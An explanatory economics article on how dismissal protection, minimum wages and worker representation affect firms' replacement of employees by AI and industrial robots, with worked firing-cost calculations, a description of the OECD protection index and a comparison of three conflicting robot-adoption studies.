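# Do worker protection rules speed or slow the replacement of employees by AI?

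## Worker protection rules and ways of measuring substitution

Worker protection rules are the laws and agreements that limit how an employer may hire, pay and dismiss people. Most were written long before today's artificial intelligence (AI), in response to arbitrary bosses, recessions and factory closures. They still matter for automation because they change what a firm gains from substitution, which means having a machine or an AI system do work that an employee did or would have been hired to do.

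The rules can slow substitution or speed it up. If dismissal is expensive, an employer has a reason to keep its present staff but also to leave vacancies open, since anyone it hires now could be expensive to dismiss later. Economists predicted both effects long before AI. The 2020 edition of *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concludes that strict protection lowers both layoffs and hiring and has little effect on total employment. The OECD's trade union advisory committee agrees in *Employment Protection Works* that the two effects largely cancel out. But in the study behind the University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026), Matjaž Koman and colleagues found that stricter rules steady a firm's employment but also lower its level. Automation adds a further complication, because software can take over a vacant post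 without anyone losing a job.

### The kinds of rule

Employment protection legislation (EPL) combines dismissal protection with limits on temporary contracts. Dismissal protection sets the grounds, procedure, notice and compensation for ending a permanent job. These requirements, together with delay and legal risk, make up the firing cost, which is the total cost of a dismissal to the firm. Limits on temporary contracts make it harder for employers to avoid that cost by hiring temporary workers. They restrict the type of work such contracts may cover or how long an employer may keep renewing them. About half of OECD countries restrict the type of work, according to the latest edition of the OECD survey, *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026).

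Minimum wages raise the cost of keeping an employee, whereas dismissal protection raises the cost of letting one go. They matter only where the employer would otherwise have paid less. Worker representation gives employees a collective say through unions, which bargain over pay and conditions, or through works councils, which are elected bodies inside a firm with rights to information, consultation and sometimes consent.

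Rules about AI itself are newer and still few. Some concern dismissals that an employer blames on AI or lets software decide. Georgieff mentions a 2013 New Zealand case in which a court struck down a dismissal "made" by AI alone. Other rules are staffing mandates, which require a person or a set number of people to be present or in charge while a machine works.

### At-will and protected employment

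Most of the United States has at-will employment, which means an employer can dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason, provided the real reason is not illegal, such as discrimination. An American with four years in a job has no general legal right to notice or severance pay, though employers must give two months' notice of mass layoffs and large plant closures.

A Dutch employer, by contrast, needs permission from the public employment service or a court before dismissing anyone. In Germany, if the works council objects and the employee sues, the employee can insist on staying at work until the court decides. French firms with more than 50 employees need official authorization for dismissals above a certain number. Rules vary across continental Europe, however, and those in Denmark and Switzerland are much closer to Britain's than to Portugal's.

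European law generally allows employers to replace people with machines. The OECD lists technological change among the reasons that countries generally accept as fair grounds for dismissal. Countries differ in how closely courts review the employer's reason. Courts in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom can reject an economic dismissal only if the stated reason was false or patently irrational, whereas judges in Italy and the Netherlands can ask whether the firm needed to make the dismissal. About two-thirds of OECD countries also set conditions, typically that the firm first try to move the worker to another post, perhaps with retraining. An employer in Europe that automates jobs therefore usually faces costs and delays, with some uncertainty about how large either will be.

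### The OECD index

Most comparative research relies on one set of OECD scores to measure how strict worker protection rules are. The OECD Secretariat reads each country's statutes, collective agreements and case law, consults national officials and experts, and scores the rules from 0 (least restrictive) to 6 (most restrictive).

The score for individual dismissals from permanent jobs gives equal weight to four categories. Procedure covers the steps and waiting time before the firm can give notice. The notice and severance category covers what the firm owes workers after nine months, four years and twenty years of service. The unfair-dismissal category covers what counts as unfair, how long the trial period lasts, and whether an unfairly dismissed worker gets compensation or the job back. Enforcement covers the time limit for complaints, the burden of proof, any advance approval by an outside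 body, and whether workers who leave by agreement can still draw unemployment benefits. The score for collective dismissals is an average across layoffs of 10, 45 and 120 people within a month. The overall index gives individual dismissals a weight of 5/7 and collective dismissals 2/7. Temporary contracts have a separate index.

These are the 2019 scores for individual dismissals in eight countries:

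| Country | Score | Procedure | Notice and severance | Unfair dismissal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| United Kingdom | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Denmark | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| France | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Italy | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Netherlands | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
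| Portugal | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The index's older scores are still fairly accurate. Georgieff, who updated the index to the rules of January 1, 2025, reports substantial increases in overall dismissal protection only in Austria, New Zealand and Portugal, and a significant fall only in Greece. The United Kingdom's Employment Rights Act, which reforms unfair-dismissal protection, became law after that cut-off, in December 2025. The UK government's *Assessing the legal and economic implications of the Employment Rights Act 2025* measures the change with a different index, from Cambridge.

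Nearly all of the United States' headline score of 1.3 comes from enforcement, where it scores high largely because workers have years to file a claim, even though they have very little to claim for. The other three columns average about 0.3 for the United States and 3.0 for the Netherlands, a far wider gap than in the headline scores. Researchers who use the headline scores in a regression therefore treat the two countries as more alike than an employment lawyer would.

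The index also omits access to labor courts and the length of proceedings, partly because comparable data are lacking and partly because the effect is ambiguous. A slow court adds to the employer's risk, but it also discourages workers from suing. The scores describe firms with 35, 150 and 350 employees, so they leave out the smallest firms, such as those with ten or fewer employees, which Germany exempts from most dismissal rules. The OECD warns against reading much into small differences in scores.

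Some researchers prefer to measure restructuring cost, which is the total cost of reorganizing a workforce per affected worker. Canton (2026), in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen*, estimates it at about 2.6 years' salary in the Netherlands and much higher in southern Europe. By comparison, the average OECD country requires 1.3 months of notice and 1.1 months of severance pay after four years' service. These measures differ, but the gap suggests that statutory minimums are a small part of the cost of a large reorganization.

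### Adoption, dismissals and reduced hiring

"Replacement by AI" can mean any of three outcomes, and a rule may increase one while reducing another. Adoption means a firm starts using a technology, whatever happens to its staff. In the dismissal channel, the firm substitutes technology for workers by laying off current employees. In the hiring channel, it does so by leaving vacancies unfilled or never creating the posts.

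An imaginary insurer has 100 claims handlers, ten of whom leave each year. An AI system would let 70 people do the work. Where dismissal is cheap, the insurer installs the system at once, lays off 30 people and from then on replaces everyone who leaves. If each dismissal costs two years' salary, the insurer delays the system because severance would cancel out the savings. But its managers expect to need fewer handlers later, so they stop hiring and cover the gaps with overtime and agency staff. After three years 70 handlers remain, and the insurer installs the system.

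The rule has delayed adoption, prevented all 30 layoffs and raised the number of unfilled posts from zero to 30. The final headcount is the same. The rule would look like a complete success to anyone who considered only layoffs, because layoff statistics leave out the 30 people who would otherwise have got those jobs. The example assumes that people leave at a steady rate, but dismissal protection tends to reduce voluntary resignations, which would slow the process.

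Data on one outcome can therefore be a poor guide to the others. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found no short-run fall in employment at European firms that adopted AI. But headcount can hold steady even with fewer openings for beginners, if fewer people are leaving. Studies of AI exposure are even less direct, because they measure the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, not the number of jobs lost.

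Studies use the word "adoption" differently. Canton distinguishes it from innovation, the development of new ideas and techniques. *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) uses the two words interchangeably because its survey counts anything new to the firm, including methods that others invented.

### Four research designs

Cross-country studies compare the behavior of firms in strict and lenient countries. Canton's study, for example, combines a 2025 survey of almost 15,000 firms with the OECD index, and adjusts for productivity, sector, firm size, exports and the supply of skilled staff. Such studies can cover many countries and a technology as recent as AI, but they cannot show that the law caused the difference. However many firms are surveyed, the law varies only between countries, and strict countries differ from lenient ones in other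 ways. TUAC, for instance, blames Europe's lag in AI investment on fragmented capital markets and scarce venture capital. As a partial check, Canton ran the same comparison on cloud computing, which needs little reorganization, and found a much weaker link. That contrast is harder to explain by a shortage of capital alone.

A difference-in-differences study compares changes instead of levels. Suppose one country tightens its dismissal law and the share of its firms with robots then rises from 10% to 14%, while in a similar country with no reform the share rises from 12% to 19%. The first country gained four percentage points and the second seven, so the estimated effect of the law is minus three points. Comparing changes removes fixed differences between the countries, but the estimate still assumes that both would have gained the same without the reform, which nobody can test directly.

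An event study extends that comparison over several years before and after the reform. Roughly, it treats each outcome as the sum of a country's usual level, a shock common to all countries that year, and an effect that depends on the time since the reform. This shows whether the effect grows or fades. It also shows whether the reforming countries were already drifting away from the others before the reform, in which case something besides the law was probably at work. It cannot separate the reform's effect from that of another change that happened at the same time.

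Manera and Uccioli used this design on manufacturing in 18 European countries between 2000 and 2016. They looked for falls of more than 20% in the index for temporary contracts and found them in only five countries: Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden. They also had little choice about which rules to study, because protection for permanent staff barely changed in those years. Researchers can use this method only on laws that governments changed, and findings about temporary contracts may not apply to the cost of dismissing permanent staff.

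In a border comparison, researchers compare neighboring places with different rules, such as two adjoining American counties in states with different minimum wages. The neighbors share a local economy, so there are fewer other explanations for a difference in employment. But firms and workers can cross the border. If a warehouse moves ten miles to the side with the lower minimum wage, the study may count its jobs as lost when they only moved. The design also suits minimum wages better than dismissal law, which in Europe usually changes at national borders, where taxes, courts and often the language change too.

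### How industrial robots differ from AI

Much of the evidence on labor law and automation comes from industrial robots, the programmable arms used in factories. How far it applies to AI is uncertain, partly because the costs differ. A firm buying a robot pays up front for the arm, the tooling, the safety equipment and the engineers who fit it into the production line, and it recovers little of that money if plans change. AI is often sold as a subscription that the firm can cancel, but using it well can still be expensive. Canton points out that firms rarely just install AI software; they often also have to redesign work, move tasks between people and retrain staff. More of the cost then comes from reorganizing staff, which is the part that employment protection rules affect.

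A welding robot can take over most of what a welder does at one station, whereas an AI system more often takes over some of the tasks in many office jobs, such as drafting, searching, coding and answering routine questions. If an AI system does 30% of the work of ten people, the firm saves no wages until it rearranges ten jobs into seven. The firm can do this by dismissing three people or waiting for three to leave.

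Robots have mostly displaced production workers without university degrees, whereas exposure to AI extends to highly paid work in law, finance and programming. A minimum wage does not directly affect whether a bank automates its analysts' work, though it may matter a good deal for a call center. Severance pay matters more for highly paid workers because it usually rises with salary and length of service. A senior analyst can be expensive to dismiss, while dismissing a recent graduate in the same office costs little, and the bank owes no severance if it never hires the graduate.

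## How firing costs and wages enter a firm's decision to automate

When a bank keeps its senior analyst but leaves a graduate post empty, the same firing cost explains both decisions. A short calculation shows why, and how large the cost must be to change either one.

Suppose an AI system could do an employee's work equally well. The employee costs w a year in pay and payroll taxes. The AI system costs K to install, including redesigning work around it, and c a year to run. Dismissing the employee costs F. The firm adds up these costs over T years, the period within which it wants an investment to pay off. The sums below ignore interest.

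If the firm keeps the employee, it pays Tw over the horizon. If it switches to AI, it pays F and K at once and then Tc. It therefore replaces the employee if

T(w − c) > K + F

For a new post, the firm has nobody to dismiss today. AI costs K + Tc. A person costs Tw, plus the risk of an expensive dismissal later. If q is the chance that the firm will have to dismiss the new hire, that risk costs qF on average. The firm gives the post to AI if

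T(w − c) + qF > K

A higher F therefore makes it harder to justify replacing an employee and easier to justify giving a new post to AI.

The chance of a later dismissal, q, includes dismissal for any reason, such as a slump, a poor match or the arrival of better AI. If managers expect AI to take over a job within two years, they would put q close to one.

F usually reduces hiring less than layoffs, because the firm is certain to pay it when it dismisses someone now but may never pay it for someone it hires. In *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, Bentolila and Bertola (1990) modelled employment under uncertainty and found that firing costs reduced firing more than hiring and slightly raised average employment. That result may be less reliable once AI is available. A firm that leaves a post empty normally loses the work the person would have done, which is a reason to hire despite F. If AI can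 do the work, the firm loses much less by not hiring.

### A worked example

In this example, w is €50,000, c is €20,000 and T is three years, so AI saves €90,000 in running costs over that period. Installation costs €60,000 for the existing job and €100,000 for the new post, and q is 0.4.

| Decision | F | Savings from AI | Cost of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing job | 0 | €90,000 | €60,000 | AI replaces the employee |
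| Existing job | €50,000 | €90,000 | €110,000 | The employee stays |
| New post | 0 | €90,000 | €100,000 | The firm hires a person |
| New post | €50,000 | €110,000, including €20,000 of expected firing cost | €100,000 | AI gets the post |

The example uses two different installation costs because the firing cost, F, affects the firm's decision only when the options are close in cost. Dismissal law would not change the decision if AI for the new post also cost €60,000 to install, when the firm would choose AI, or if it cost €150,000, when the firm would hire a person.

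The example also tends to overstate the hiring effect by using the same F for both jobs, since a recent hire usually costs less to dismiss. The firm uses AI for the new post only if F exceeds €25,000, or six months' pay. The OECD's average notice and severance after four years, about €10,000 in this example, would not change the decision. For F to be high enough, the firm would need to expect a contested dismissal, a costly negotiated plan or a large reorganization.

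Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, collected 250 restructuring plans at large firms and estimated the cost per dismissed employee at 31 months' average salary in Germany, 7 in the United States and 2 to 3 in Denmark and Switzerland. At a salary of €50,000, that is about €129,000, €29,000 and €8,000 to €13,000. Canton's estimate for the Netherlands, which draws on the same work, is €130,000. The firm in the example keeps the existing job if F is at least €30,000, so it would keep the job at the German or Dutch figure and automate it at the Danish one. A small firm that dismisses one person may pay far less than these averages.

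Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labor market with 25 firms and 300 human job seekers, using a version of the layoff condition without K. Firms dismissed a person if 12 periods of wage savings exceeded the firing cost. They dismissed about 22 people per run when AI cost 70% or 80% of the human wage, and none at 90%, though people still lost work to AI in hiring. Costs vary more among real firms, so a change in F or c would probably affect dismissals more gradually.

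### When AI gets cheaper

If c falls to €5,000, AI saves €135,000 over three years, which exceeds the €110,000 cost of switching, so the firm replaces the protected employee too. Without the firing cost F, the firm would have replaced the employee once c fell below €30,000. With F, it waits until c falls to about €13,300. That delays the dismissal by between three and four years if c falls by 20% a year, or by about 14 months if c halves every year.

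*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that falling AI costs can only strengthen AI's position if the cost of human workers stays fixed and switching costs are negligible. K and F are both switching costs. Because of them, an employee can keep a job for years after AI has become cheaper to run, but since they are fixed sums, they protect the job less as the yearly saving grows.

If F is large enough, a firm with a short horizon would keep the employee even if the AI were free. At the German figure, switching would cost €189,000, but three years of wages come to only €150,000. A firm that looks five years ahead would switch, because with c at €5,000 it would save €225,000 before the cost of switching. A firm can also wait for the employee to leave, as the insurer with 100 claims handlers did, and then automate the post without paying F.

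Expecting to automate later can also be a reason to hire now. *Looking Ahead at the Effects of Automation* (Guimarães and Gil, 2020) models an economy in which people are usually better at new tasks and machines catch up later. Firms enter a market with human staff partly because they expect larger profits after automating, so better machines increase both job creation and job destruction. The paper's example is Uber, whose share prospectus counted future driverless cars toward its value while the company still depended on drivers. A firing cost would make this sequence less attractive, since the firm would have to pay F when it replaced its staff.

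### Minimum wages and the firm's output

A binding minimum wage raises w, which increases the savings from AI for existing jobs and new posts alike.

A hypothetical call center has ten agents who each cost €26,000 a year. An AI system would cost €600,000 to install and €8,000 a year to run for each agent it replaced. Over three years it would save €540,000, less than the installation cost, so the firm keeps its agents. If a new minimum wage raises the cost of an agent to €30,000, the saving rises to €660,000 and the system pays off. A firing cost of €10,000 per agent would raise the cost of switching to €700,000, and the firm would keep its agents for now. A new call center would still choose AI at the higher wage because it has nobody to dismiss.

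This calculation assumes that the firm keeps all its business. Higher labor costs may force it to raise prices and lose customers. If the call center then needs only eight agents, the AI system saves just €528,000, which is less than it costs, so the firm cuts two jobs without automating. A fall in employment after a minimum wage increase is therefore weak evidence of automation unless researchers also observe what the firm bought.

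Firing costs can reduce output in a similar way, because they make expansion riskier. In the model from *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026), restructuring costs raise the level of productivity a firm needs for adopting a technology to be worthwhile. Some adopters then expand and hire, while others shrink. If restructuring costs rise with firm size, the most productive large firms may not adopt. A rule that blocks adoption could therefore prevent some hiring at firms that would have grown.

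A firm that adopts AI also affects demand for other firms' goods. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm compares the cost of AI with the wage for each task, much as above but without F. Workers spend a larger share of their income on the sector's goods than owners do, so layoffs at one firm reduce sales at the others. Each firm leaves most of that loss out of its calculation.

### The value of waiting

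A firm often has to guess what AI will cost and how well it will work, and a dismissal is hard to undo.

Suppose the existing job now has a horizon of four years, and the yearly running cost of AI will turn out to be either €5,000 or €35,000, with equal chances. The average is still €20,000. With F at €50,000, switching now saves €120,000 on average and costs €110,000, so the expected gain is €10,000 and the simple rule favours switching. But suppose the firm can wait a year and learn the true cost. If AI proves cheap, the firm switches, saves €135,000 over the remaining three years and gains €25,000. If AI proves expensive, the firm keeps its employee and loses nothing. Waiting therefore gains €12,500 on average, which is more than switching now. Without F, switching now would gain €60,000 and waiting only €37,500. The firing cost makes waiting worthwhile because it adds to the money the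 firm can't recover if it switches now and AI proves expensive.

Tewari (2026) works out the more general case in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. Tewari, who works at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, compares full deployment, waiting and a pilot, which costs little and teaches the firm how to use AI. Greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of waiting and of piloting, but not of deploying now, because a firm that waits or pilots can still decide against full deployment if the news is bad. A pilot beats waiting if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs.

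Faster progress can also delay full deployment. A system installed today may capture only part of later improvements, for example because the firm has built its workflow around one model. Leaving aside what the firm learns by using the system, faster expected progress favors waiting if the chance that later adoption will be profitable (say, 70%) is greater than the share of the improvement that today's system would capture (say, 40%). Tewari's model has no firing cost, but adding one, F, would increase the sunk cost of deployment that produces these results.

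Uncertainty therefore adds to the delay that F causes in replacing current employees. Its effect on new posts is harder to predict, because hiring a protected employee is also a commitment the firm may regret. The firm may leave the post empty, use temporary staff or run a pilot until it knows more.

### Machines as the flexible option

Dismissal rules also affect the decision to automate when a firm's demand rises and falls. Suppose a firm needs ten people for half of each year and six for the other half, at €50,000 a year each. If it can hire and dismiss freely, it pays for eight on average. If it can do neither and has no access to temporary staff, it pays for ten all year. An AI service that bills by use would cost both firms the same, €20,000 for each year of one person's work. Over three years, AI would save €72,000 per post at the flexible firm and €102,000 at the protected one. If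 installation cost €100,000 per post, only the protected firm would automate.

Presidente (2017), in *Labor Services At Will*, builds a model on this idea. Firms must commit to workers before they know what each task will cost, but can assign robots afterwards. A firm chooses robots if

(w / r) × exp(εσ²/2) > 1

where r is the rental price of a robot, σ measures how much costs fluctuate and ε how easily the firm can shift production between tasks. With steady costs (σ = 0), the firm simply picks whichever is cheaper. With ε at 2 and σ at 0.3, it would choose robots even if they cost 9% more than workers, and with σ at 0.5 it would accept 28% more. Strict dismissal rules should therefore increase automation most in volatile industries, a prediction that Presidente tested on robot data.

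The model treats the cost of installing the robots as already spent. Fornino and Manera (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, assume that installation is slow and costly. Installing a typical spot-welding robot in the American car industry costs about three times as much as the robot itself. In their main model, firms can hire and dismiss workers at will, so they use robots for steady output and people for sudden increases. Workers keep some of the jobs even where robots are cheaper and equally capable, but those jobs become short and unstable.

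Fornino and Manera then add costs of hiring and firing. As these costs approach the cost of adjusting the stock of robots, workers lose the advantage of flexibility and employment falls toward zero. If the price of robots drops suddenly, employment at first falls more slowly in a rigid labor market, where hiring and firing are costly, than in a flexible one, but after about ten years it is lower. If the price falls gradually and firms expect it, those in the rigid market adopt robots earlier to spread out the cost of shrinking their workforce. The simulations are illustrative and assume fixed wages and a robot price that falls to zero, so the ten years are not a forecast.

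Both models imply that the outcome depends on whether people or machines are easier to adjust. An AI subscription is usually easier to adjust than a welding line, so AI weakens the advantage in flexibility that kept people employed beside robots. This also makes Presidente's assumption more plausible for AI than for factory equipment.

### Hold-up

Hold-up occurs when one side uses its bargaining power to take part of the return on an investment that the other side has already paid for. Suppose a firm spends €40,000 on equipment that lets one employee produce €100,000 worth of goods, and only then negotiates pay. If the firm could resell the equipment at full price, the two sides would bargain over the remaining €60,000 and, with equal bargaining power, get €30,000 each. If the equipment were worthless elsewhere, they would bargain over the whole €100,000. The employee would get €50,000,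 and the firm would be left with €10,000 after paying for the equipment. If the employee could get 70%, the firm would lose €10,000, so a firm that expected this would not invest.

*Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) models a firm that can buy equipment for its employees to use or robots that need no operator and do not negotiate. When workers have more bargaining power, firms spend less on equipment that makes employees more productive and more on machines that replace them, especially in industries where little of the investment can be recovered. For AI, the model would predict less spending on a tool that helps claims handlers and more on a system that settles claims by itself.

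Dismissal protection can add to hold-up, because an employee has more bargaining power if the firm must pay the firing cost F to dismiss them. Full automation may not remove the problem, since the few specialists who keep an AI system running could also demand a share of its returns. Presidente argues that firms can reprogram or resell robots, and that the engineers who run them are less likely to come into conflict with management, but Fornino and Manera treat most installation costs as unrecoverable and specific to the firm.

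Firms may gain from being able to automate even if they never do. In Leduc and Liu's model in *Robots or Workers?*, a firm that cannot fill a vacancy can use a robot instead. That option weakens job seekers' bargaining power and keeps wages down. It also makes vacancies more valuable, so firms create more of them. If AI has the same effect, the threat of replacement could limit hold-up while people still do the work.

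### Job security and training

The remaining argument is that protection leads firms to use AI alongside their staff. In the standard theory of training, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, firms do not pay to teach skills that are useful to other employers. A trained employee could demand a raise equal to the full value of the new skills, or leave for an employer who would pay it.

Acemoglu and Pischke's *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* shows that a firm has a reason to pay for general training when the training raises productivity more than pay, because the firm keeps part of the gain. Minimum wages and union pay scales can compress wages in this way, which is why the paper suggests that Europe's and Japan's regulated labor markets may produce more firm-paid training than America's.

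This gives the firm in the worked example a third choice. For €20,000, it could buy an AI tool and train its employee to use it. Output would rise by €20,000 a year and pay by €5,000, so the firm would gain €45,000 over three years, or €25,000 after paying for the tool and training. Without F, the firm would gain €30,000 by replacing the employee, so it would do that instead. With F at €50,000, it would lose €20,000 by replacing the employee, so training would be the better choice. The firm adopts AI in both cases, but the employee stays in the second. If pay rose by the full €20,000, the firm would gain nothing from training.

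A firm recovers the cost of training only if the employee stays long enough. If the employee resigns after a year, the firm has spent €20,000 to gain €15,000. TUAC's *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026) similarly argues that high turnover may hinder technologies that depend on experience and tacit knowledge. Dismissal protection helps if it keeps people in their jobs longer. This mechanism is separate from wage compression, and a country can have either without the other.

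The evidence on training is less specific than the theory. *Minimum Wages and On-the-job Training* examined American minimum wage increases between 1987 and 1992 and found no evidence that they reduced training for low-wage workers, contrary to Becker's prediction, though this does not show that they increased it. *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?* argues that compressed wages make firms more willing to train, but that firms may pay for training even without them. Secure employees might feel less need to learn. Canton cites Dutch research that links AI adoption to how much competition workers feel in the labor market.

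### Predictions and the data to test them

Several of these mechanisms would have the same effect on total employment or on the share of firms using AI, so those measures cannot distinguish between them. The table lists more specific data for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Predicted effect | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing cost for present staff | Fewer dismissals and later adoption | Layoffs and adoption dates at similar firms before and after a change in dismissal law |
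| Expected firing cost for new hires | Fewer permanent hires and more new work for AI | Vacancies and permanent hires in jobs that AI can do, set against temporary hires |
| Higher minimum wage | More substitution through both dismissals and reduced hiring | Technology purchases and low-wage jobs at firms on either side of a border |
| Lower output because of higher costs | Fewer jobs and less adoption | Prices, sales and closures, including at firms that bought no technology |
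| Value of waiting | Later full deployment and more pilots | Dates of pilots and full deployments, compared with the firm's uncertainty and firing costs |
| Volatile demand | More automation under strict rules if machines are easier to adjust than staff | Adoption in volatile and steady industries under the same law |
| Hold-up | Less investment in tools for staff and more in machines that replace them | Spending on each type, by how much of the investment the firm could recover |
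| Job security and training | More AI use by existing staff and fewer dismissals | Training budgets, length of service and AI use among employees who stay |

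## Dismissal protection, robots and labor-saving innovation

Economists have two decades of data on industrial robots with which to study how dismissal law affects automation, but two of the main studies reach opposite conclusions. Presidente's 2017 paper links strict dismissal rules to more robots, especially in volatile industries, while *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) links them to fewer.

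Both studies count robots with data from the International Federation of Robotics, which collects shipment figures from national trade associations. Both measure dismissal law with versions of a University of Cambridge index, which averages scores from 0 to 1 on nine features, including notice, redundancy pay, reinstatement and acceptable grounds for dismissal.

Robot use varies widely between countries. Car makers use about 5 robots per thousand employees in Ireland, 40 in the Netherlands and roughly 100 in Belgium, France, Japan and South Korea, according to Presidente's later paper on hold-up. France and the Netherlands have similar OECD scores for dismissal protection, so the law can explain only part of the variation.

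### More robots in volatile industries

Presidente followed 18 industries in 14 OECD countries from 1993 to 2013. In simplified form, the regression is

ln(robots per employee) = β₁(D × σ) + β₂D + β₃ ln(w/r) + controls

D is the strictness of dismissal law, σ is the volatility of an industry's output, and w/r is the price of labor relative to robots. The controls remove fixed differences between countries, industries and years, along with long-run trends. If firms buy robots because staffing levels are hard to adjust, β₁ should be positive.

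Dismissal law could affect how much output fluctuates. Presidente therefore measured each industry's volatility in the United States, which has the least restrictive law, and excluded the United States from the regressions.

The estimate of β₁ is 34.8 when σ measures unpredictable changes in output over time. It is 32.3 with a second measure, available only for manufacturing, that compares growth rates among narrow industries in the same sector. In 2001, for example, Finland gave workers facing dismissal a right to a hearing and gave dismissed workers priority in rehiring, but also shortened notice. Together, these changes raised D by 0.24. At the average volatility of 0.06, the implied effect is 34.8 × 0.06 × 0.24, or about 0.5. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this means about 65% more robots per employee than the same reform would bring in an industry with no volatility.

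For car making, one of the most volatile industries, the predicted log difference after such a reform is about 1.5. Presidente describes this as almost a tripling, but it is a factor of about 4.5. Either would be a remarkably large effect for a reform of hearings and rehiring. Relative to the same industries in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, Finland's volatile industries added more robots after 2001 than its other industries did. But this evidence comes from one country, and any other shock to its volatile industries around 2001 could have produced the same pattern.

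The sign of β₁ is more robust than its size. It does not depend on the car industry, or on Finland and Portugal, whose laws changed most, and it is also positive with the OECD index. But when Presidente accounts for a possible effect of robots on wages, the manufacturing estimate rises from 32 to 90, and a different correction raises the all-industry estimate from 35 to 108. The original standard errors also ignore that all industries in a country share one dismissal law. Accounting for this triples the standard error of the 34.8 estimate, from 4.1 to 12.5, though the estimate remains statistically significant.

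Labor costs appear to matter more than dismissal law. A one-standard-deviation increase in the relative price of labor raises the log of robots per employee by 0.8, compared with 0.3 for a one-standard-deviation increase in D × σ.

### Fewer robots in strict countries

Traverso and colleagues studied eight broad industries, none of them services, in 18 European countries and the United States. Their outcome is the number of robots an industry added between 2006 and 2016, divided by its workforce in 2006:

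robots added per worker = β₁D + β₂K + β₃(D × K) + controls

K is capital intensity, the value of an industry's capital divided by its yearly sales. It is a proxy for the risk of hold-up, because a few workers who are hard to dismiss can stop production at an expensive plant. For that reason, Traverso and colleagues expected β₃ to be positive. They had no firm prediction for β₁, because robots can replace staff but are also an investment that firing costs make riskier.

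Across five versions of the model, β₁ lies between −21 and −33 and β₃ between 9 and 13. In the fullest version, the effect of moving from no protection to the maximum is

−33.5 + 12.4K

robots per thousand workers over the decade. (The paper labels the unit "robots per worker," but its averages of 6.7 in 2006 and 12.7 in 2016 make sense only per thousand.) No country moves that far, so a smaller step is more informative. At the median capital intensity of 0.54, a country one standard deviation stricter than another added about four fewer robots per thousand workers. The average industry added six.

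The effect of strict rules on robot adoption would turn positive only at a capital intensity of 2.7, and nine out of ten industries in the sample are at 1.5 or below. At 1.5 the estimate is still −15, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Hold-up may therefore weaken the link between strict rules and low robot adoption, but it does not reverse that link in most industries.

The pattern holds with a different measure of capital intensity, with weighting by employment, and with controls for each country's legal tradition. It also appears in both halves of the decade. The main weakness of the evidence is that dismissal laws barely changed. Only about 3% of the variation in the Cambridge scores came from changes within countries, so the negative estimate depends on comparing 19 countries that differ in many other ways. When Traverso and colleagues control for everything fixed about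 each country, they cannot estimate β₁. The estimate of β₃ stays near 9, but with weaker statistical support. The researchers make no causal claim and add that lawmakers may have written the rules with future technology in mind.

A few robot-heavy industries may also strongly influence the results. Industries added six robots per thousand workers on average, but the median industry added only 1.5, and none of the main checks leaves out car making.

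Traverso and colleagues also split the index into substantive rules, which restrict a firm's ability to dismiss workers, and procedural rules, which govern how it must do so. Only the substantive rules had a consistently significant link with robots, which they take as support for their interpretation. But in the fullest model the procedural estimate is −37, about twice the substantive estimate of −18, though far less precise, with a standard error of 21 compared with 6. Procedural rules could therefore matter a good deal without the effect being detectable in this sample.

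### Robots as protection against hold-up

Presidente's later study, from 2022, uses data on 35 OECD countries from 1993 to 2015 and compares industries by how much of an investment firms would lose if production stopped. Presidente measured this by the share of used equipment in American firms' equipment purchases in 1994, reasoning that firms buy little used equipment in industries where it is hard to resell. By this measure, sunk costs are highest in car making and chemicals and lowest in construction.

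In industries with high sunk costs, firms bought more robots where labor was stronger. Moving from the bottom to the top of a scale of employee representation added about 0.4 robots per thousand employees a year, relative to an average industry. Constitutional labor rights and wide coverage by union agreements added between 0.2 and 0.3, while union membership made no clear difference. These effects are sizable compared with the average industry's purchases of about 0.5 robots per thousand employees a year.

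Total investment, by contrast, was about 26% lower in industries with high sunk costs in countries whose constitutions protect labor rights. Hold-up theory predicts both results. But robots bought to weaken workers' bargaining power may not be very productive. Traverso and colleagues point to General Motors and Fiat, which automated heavily in the 1980s, partly to reduce the influence of shop stewards, and ended up automating too much.

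The 2022 study measures bargaining rights, and its controls remove anything that affects all of a country's industries equally in a given year, including the average effect of dismissal law. It therefore offers no direct evidence on firing costs.

### Why the robot studies disagree

| | Presidente, 2017 | Traverso and colleagues | Presidente, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 14 countries, 18 industries, 1993–2013 | 19 countries, 8 industries, 2006–2016 | 35 countries, 18 industries, 1993–2015 |
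| Outcome | Log of robots per employee | Robots added over ten years, per worker in 2006 | Robots bought each year per thousand employees |
| Institution | Dismissal law | Dismissal law | Labor rights, representation and unions |
| Main comparison | Volatile and steady industries as laws change | Strict and lenient countries | Industries with high and low sunk costs |
| Finding | Strict law goes with more robots in volatile industries | Strict law goes with fewer robots, less so in capital-intensive industries | Strong labor goes with more robots where sunk costs are high |

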